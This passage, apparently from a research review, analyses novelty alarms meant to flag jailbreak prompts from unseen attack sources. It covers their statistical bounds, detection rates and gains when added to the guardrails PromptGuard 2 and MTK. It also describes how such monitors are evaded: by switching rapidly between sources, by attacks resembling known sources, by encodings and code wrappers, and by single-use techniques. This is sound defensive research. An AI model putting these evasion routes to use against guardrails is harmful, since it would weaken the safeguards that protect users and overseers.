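With 99 set-aside prompts per source, $b=\log 100\approx4.61$ and $b^2/2\approx10.6$. Setting $L=3$, $K=10$ and $\eta=0.05$ gives $\log 600\approx6.4$. A margin of 2 then requires a window of 17 prompts, a margin of 1 requires 68, and a margin of 0.5 requires 272, because halving the margin quadruples the window.

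The actual method uses ten, so at a margin of 1 the bound on the chance of a miss is 11.7, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. At a margin of 2 the bound is 0.69, which guarantees only a 31% chance of detection. The margin can't be much larger than 2 in this example, because evidence can't exceed 4.61 and the threshold is about 2.4. Even if every prompt were farther from every known source than all the set-aside prompts are, the guaranteed chance of detection would be only 71%.

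Bounds like this are usually loose, so the method can do much better than its guarantee. But only experiments can justify a ten-prompt window.

### How often the alarm found new sources

Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn on four open models. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the held-out method halfway through. The researchers set thresholds using only known sources, allowing false alarms on at most 1% of streams from a single source and 5% of streams that switched between known sources.

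The window method detected the new source in 45.8% of streams. The confidence interval is wide, from 34% to 63%, because there were only eleven attack methods and some were much easier to detect than others.

A cumulative method that never discards evidence detected 64.8%. For each prompt it takes the p-value of the best-fitting source, raises it to allow for chance in the set-aside prompts, and updates a running score:

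$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\,\bigl(1+\lambda(1-2p_t)\bigr).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5 and the raised p-value is 0.3 for every prompt. The second factor is then always 1.2, and the cumulative method's score passes 68.7, its threshold in the main test, after 14 prompts, even though each prompt gives only weak evidence. With 99 set-aside prompts and ten sources, the unraised p-value would be about 0.126, which is evidence of only 2.1 per prompt. The window method, whose threshold in this test was 2.56, would therefore probably never raise an alarm, however long the stream.

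The cumulative method also accumulates errors over long streams. In a further test with fixed thresholds, Qian and colleagues lengthened streams from a single known source from 40 prompts to 1,000. False alarms rose from 0.05% to 1% of streams for the window method and from zero to 14.8% for the cumulative one. Defenders therefore have to set the threshold for the stream length they expect. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a common test for changes in a stream after every observation without any such correction, and the test raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 75% in another.

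Across the eleven attack methods, the correlation between the estimated margin and the detection rate was 0.98. This is weaker support for the theory than it sounds, because the margin and the alarm both use the same p-values, so we would expect sources with more evidence against them to set off more alarms. A defender also can't use the margin to predict which future attacks the alarm will miss, because estimating it requires prompts from the new source.

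### Adding the alarm to a guardrail

Qian and colleagues also measured whether the alarm stops attacks that a guardrail misses. They tested two guardrails, PromptGuard 2 and MTK. MTK comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), uses a model's internal activations, and needs no examples of jailbreaks. After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review.

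| Guardrail | Successful attacks stopped by the guardrail alone | With the window method | With the cumulative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points come from an offline replay of recorded attacks on one Llama 2 model. The replay assumes that escalation always prevents the harm, and its attackers can't react. Qian and colleagues point out that the gain could not have been negative, because the alarm can only add interventions.

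The alarms should catch more of the successful attacks than stopping the same number of unflagged prompts at random would, but a rough calculation from the published counts suggests that they don't. PromptGuard 2 missed 1,228 successful attacks in streams of 29,200 prompts in total. If it flagged about 31% of those prompts, as it did in streams that switched between known sources, then about 6% of the prompts it let through were successful attacks. Among the extra prompts that the alarms stopped, the share was 5.3% for the window method and 5.8% for the cumulative one. For MTK, the estimated share among the prompts it let through is 9.5%, compared with 7.3% and 7.7% among those the two alarms stopped.

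The alarm does find streams from new sources, as intended, but most prompts in those streams fail, as most other attacks do. Qian and colleagues tried an alternative alarm that averages the guardrail's own risk score over ten prompts, and it stopped no additional successful attacks. But they had set it to go off much less often, so the comparison doesn't show that measuring novelty works better.

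### What the alarm needs

Like Angell and colleagues' similarity measure, the method needs access to a model's activations. It also needs a stream of prompts. A new technique used only once will not trigger an alarm, because that takes at least three prompts.

The streams in these tests contain only attacks. Most prompts in real traffic are harmless, and these probably don't resemble any attack source either, so ordinary users could set off the alarm. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports a similar problem with a detector fitted only to familiar harmless inputs. The detector wrongly flagged many harmless inputs from a new field, such as questions about medical images, and its precision fell sharply. A defender could use a filter to send only suspected attacks to the alarm, but the alarm would then miss any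 new attack that the filter classified as harmless.

The theory also assumes that each source stays the same until an abrupt switch, so it doesn't cover gradual drift. Rapid switching also makes detection harder. When an attacker alternated between a known and a new source every 12 prompts, the window method raised an alarm in 45% of the new source's segments. With a switch every three prompts, this fell to 8%, because the known attacks kept lowering the average. Still, 61% of those streams had at least one alarm during a new-source segment.

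Some new sources may be undetectable at any length. If a new source produces the same p-values as a known one, no method that uses only these p-values can tell them apart. This can happen because principal component analysis keeps the directions that matter for known attacks and may discard the directions in which a new attack differs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this problem with image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The 32 directions that best revealed one unfamiliar set of images made other unfamiliar sets harder to detect. In a smaller example, they trained a classifier on planes, cats and trucks, then used distances in its activations to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had never required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats.

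Language models learn from much broader data, so their activations probably separate more kinds of input. Doubling the number of directions from 32 to 64 barely changed the detection rate for the eleven attack methods, which stayed at about 47%. That is reassuring about those eleven, but a defender can't choose the right directions for an attack nobody has seen.

### Novelty is not success

A detector that correctly identified every unfamiliar input would still miss some failures and raise some false alarms. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) showed this for image classifiers by simulating such a detector. In most of the tests, more than 7% of the classifier's errors were on familiar images, so the detector missed them. When the unfamiliar images were blurred or brightened versions of ordinary ones, it also rejected many that the classifier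 had labelled correctly. Applied to attacks, such a detector would miss old ones that still work and flag new ones that would fail.

An alarm could still help with later forecasts. Qian and colleagues suggest that the defender collect more prompts from the new source, note which ones succeed, and add the source to the record. Conformal methods can turn such a record into a set of plausible outcomes for each new prompt, guaranteed to contain the true outcome at least, say, 90% of the time. These sets can still be uninformative. If 30% of a source's attacks succeed and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, most sets have to contain both "success" and "failure". Qian and colleagues did not test this step.

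### New attacks that look familiar

Most of the sources the alarm misses are close to a known source. Missing them would matter little if old defences also worked on them.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, leaving out one type at a time. Three of the five types they tested closely resemble others, and the detector caught 96% to 100% of each. It caught 92% of ethical appeals, the type least like the rest. The differences are small. A classifier also assigned most of the type labels and made some errors, so the training data probably included a few examples of each "unseen" type.

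There is also evidence that guardrails miss more attacks when they look unfamiliar. In *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the guardrail LlamaGuard blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain language, but 50% of the same requests inside a template, 20% inside computer code and 12% in an encoding. Yang's team built a detector that flags such prompts by their distance from familiar ones. It scored 96 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of new attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.

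A field study then found threats that looked familiar and still got through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detector on six new threats to a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. The detector flagged no prompts from two of them, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and about physical harm, because the prompts read like ordinary text. The guardrail's F1 scores on these two were only 22 and 61. On the other four threats, the guardrail scored between 52 and 84, and the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts.

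So a new threat can look familiar and still defeat an old defence. The study can't show how often this happens, because Ming's team chose threats that had already got past the guardrail. The two threats the detector missed also had new payloads but used no unusual exploit. Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods, all with harmful requests from two standard collections, so their results don't cover new payloads.

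Whether a threat looks familiar also depends on how similarity is measured. Ming and colleagues argue that new harmful topics are far from the training data in meaning even when their form is ordinary. They therefore added a second signal that compares the meaning of each conversation with its ten nearest training examples. People review any cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations. Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats this signal found, and they write that such gaps are discovered mainly through customers.

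Qian and colleagues may already have the data to answer the question for new exploits. They have the margin of each held-out attack method, the outcomes of its attacks and, for most of the methods on one model, the decisions of two guardrails. They could check whether the guardrails catch more of the attacks with small margins, and whether the success rate of the nearest known source predicts that of the new one. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Ball and colleagues found that similar internal effects can go with very different success rates.
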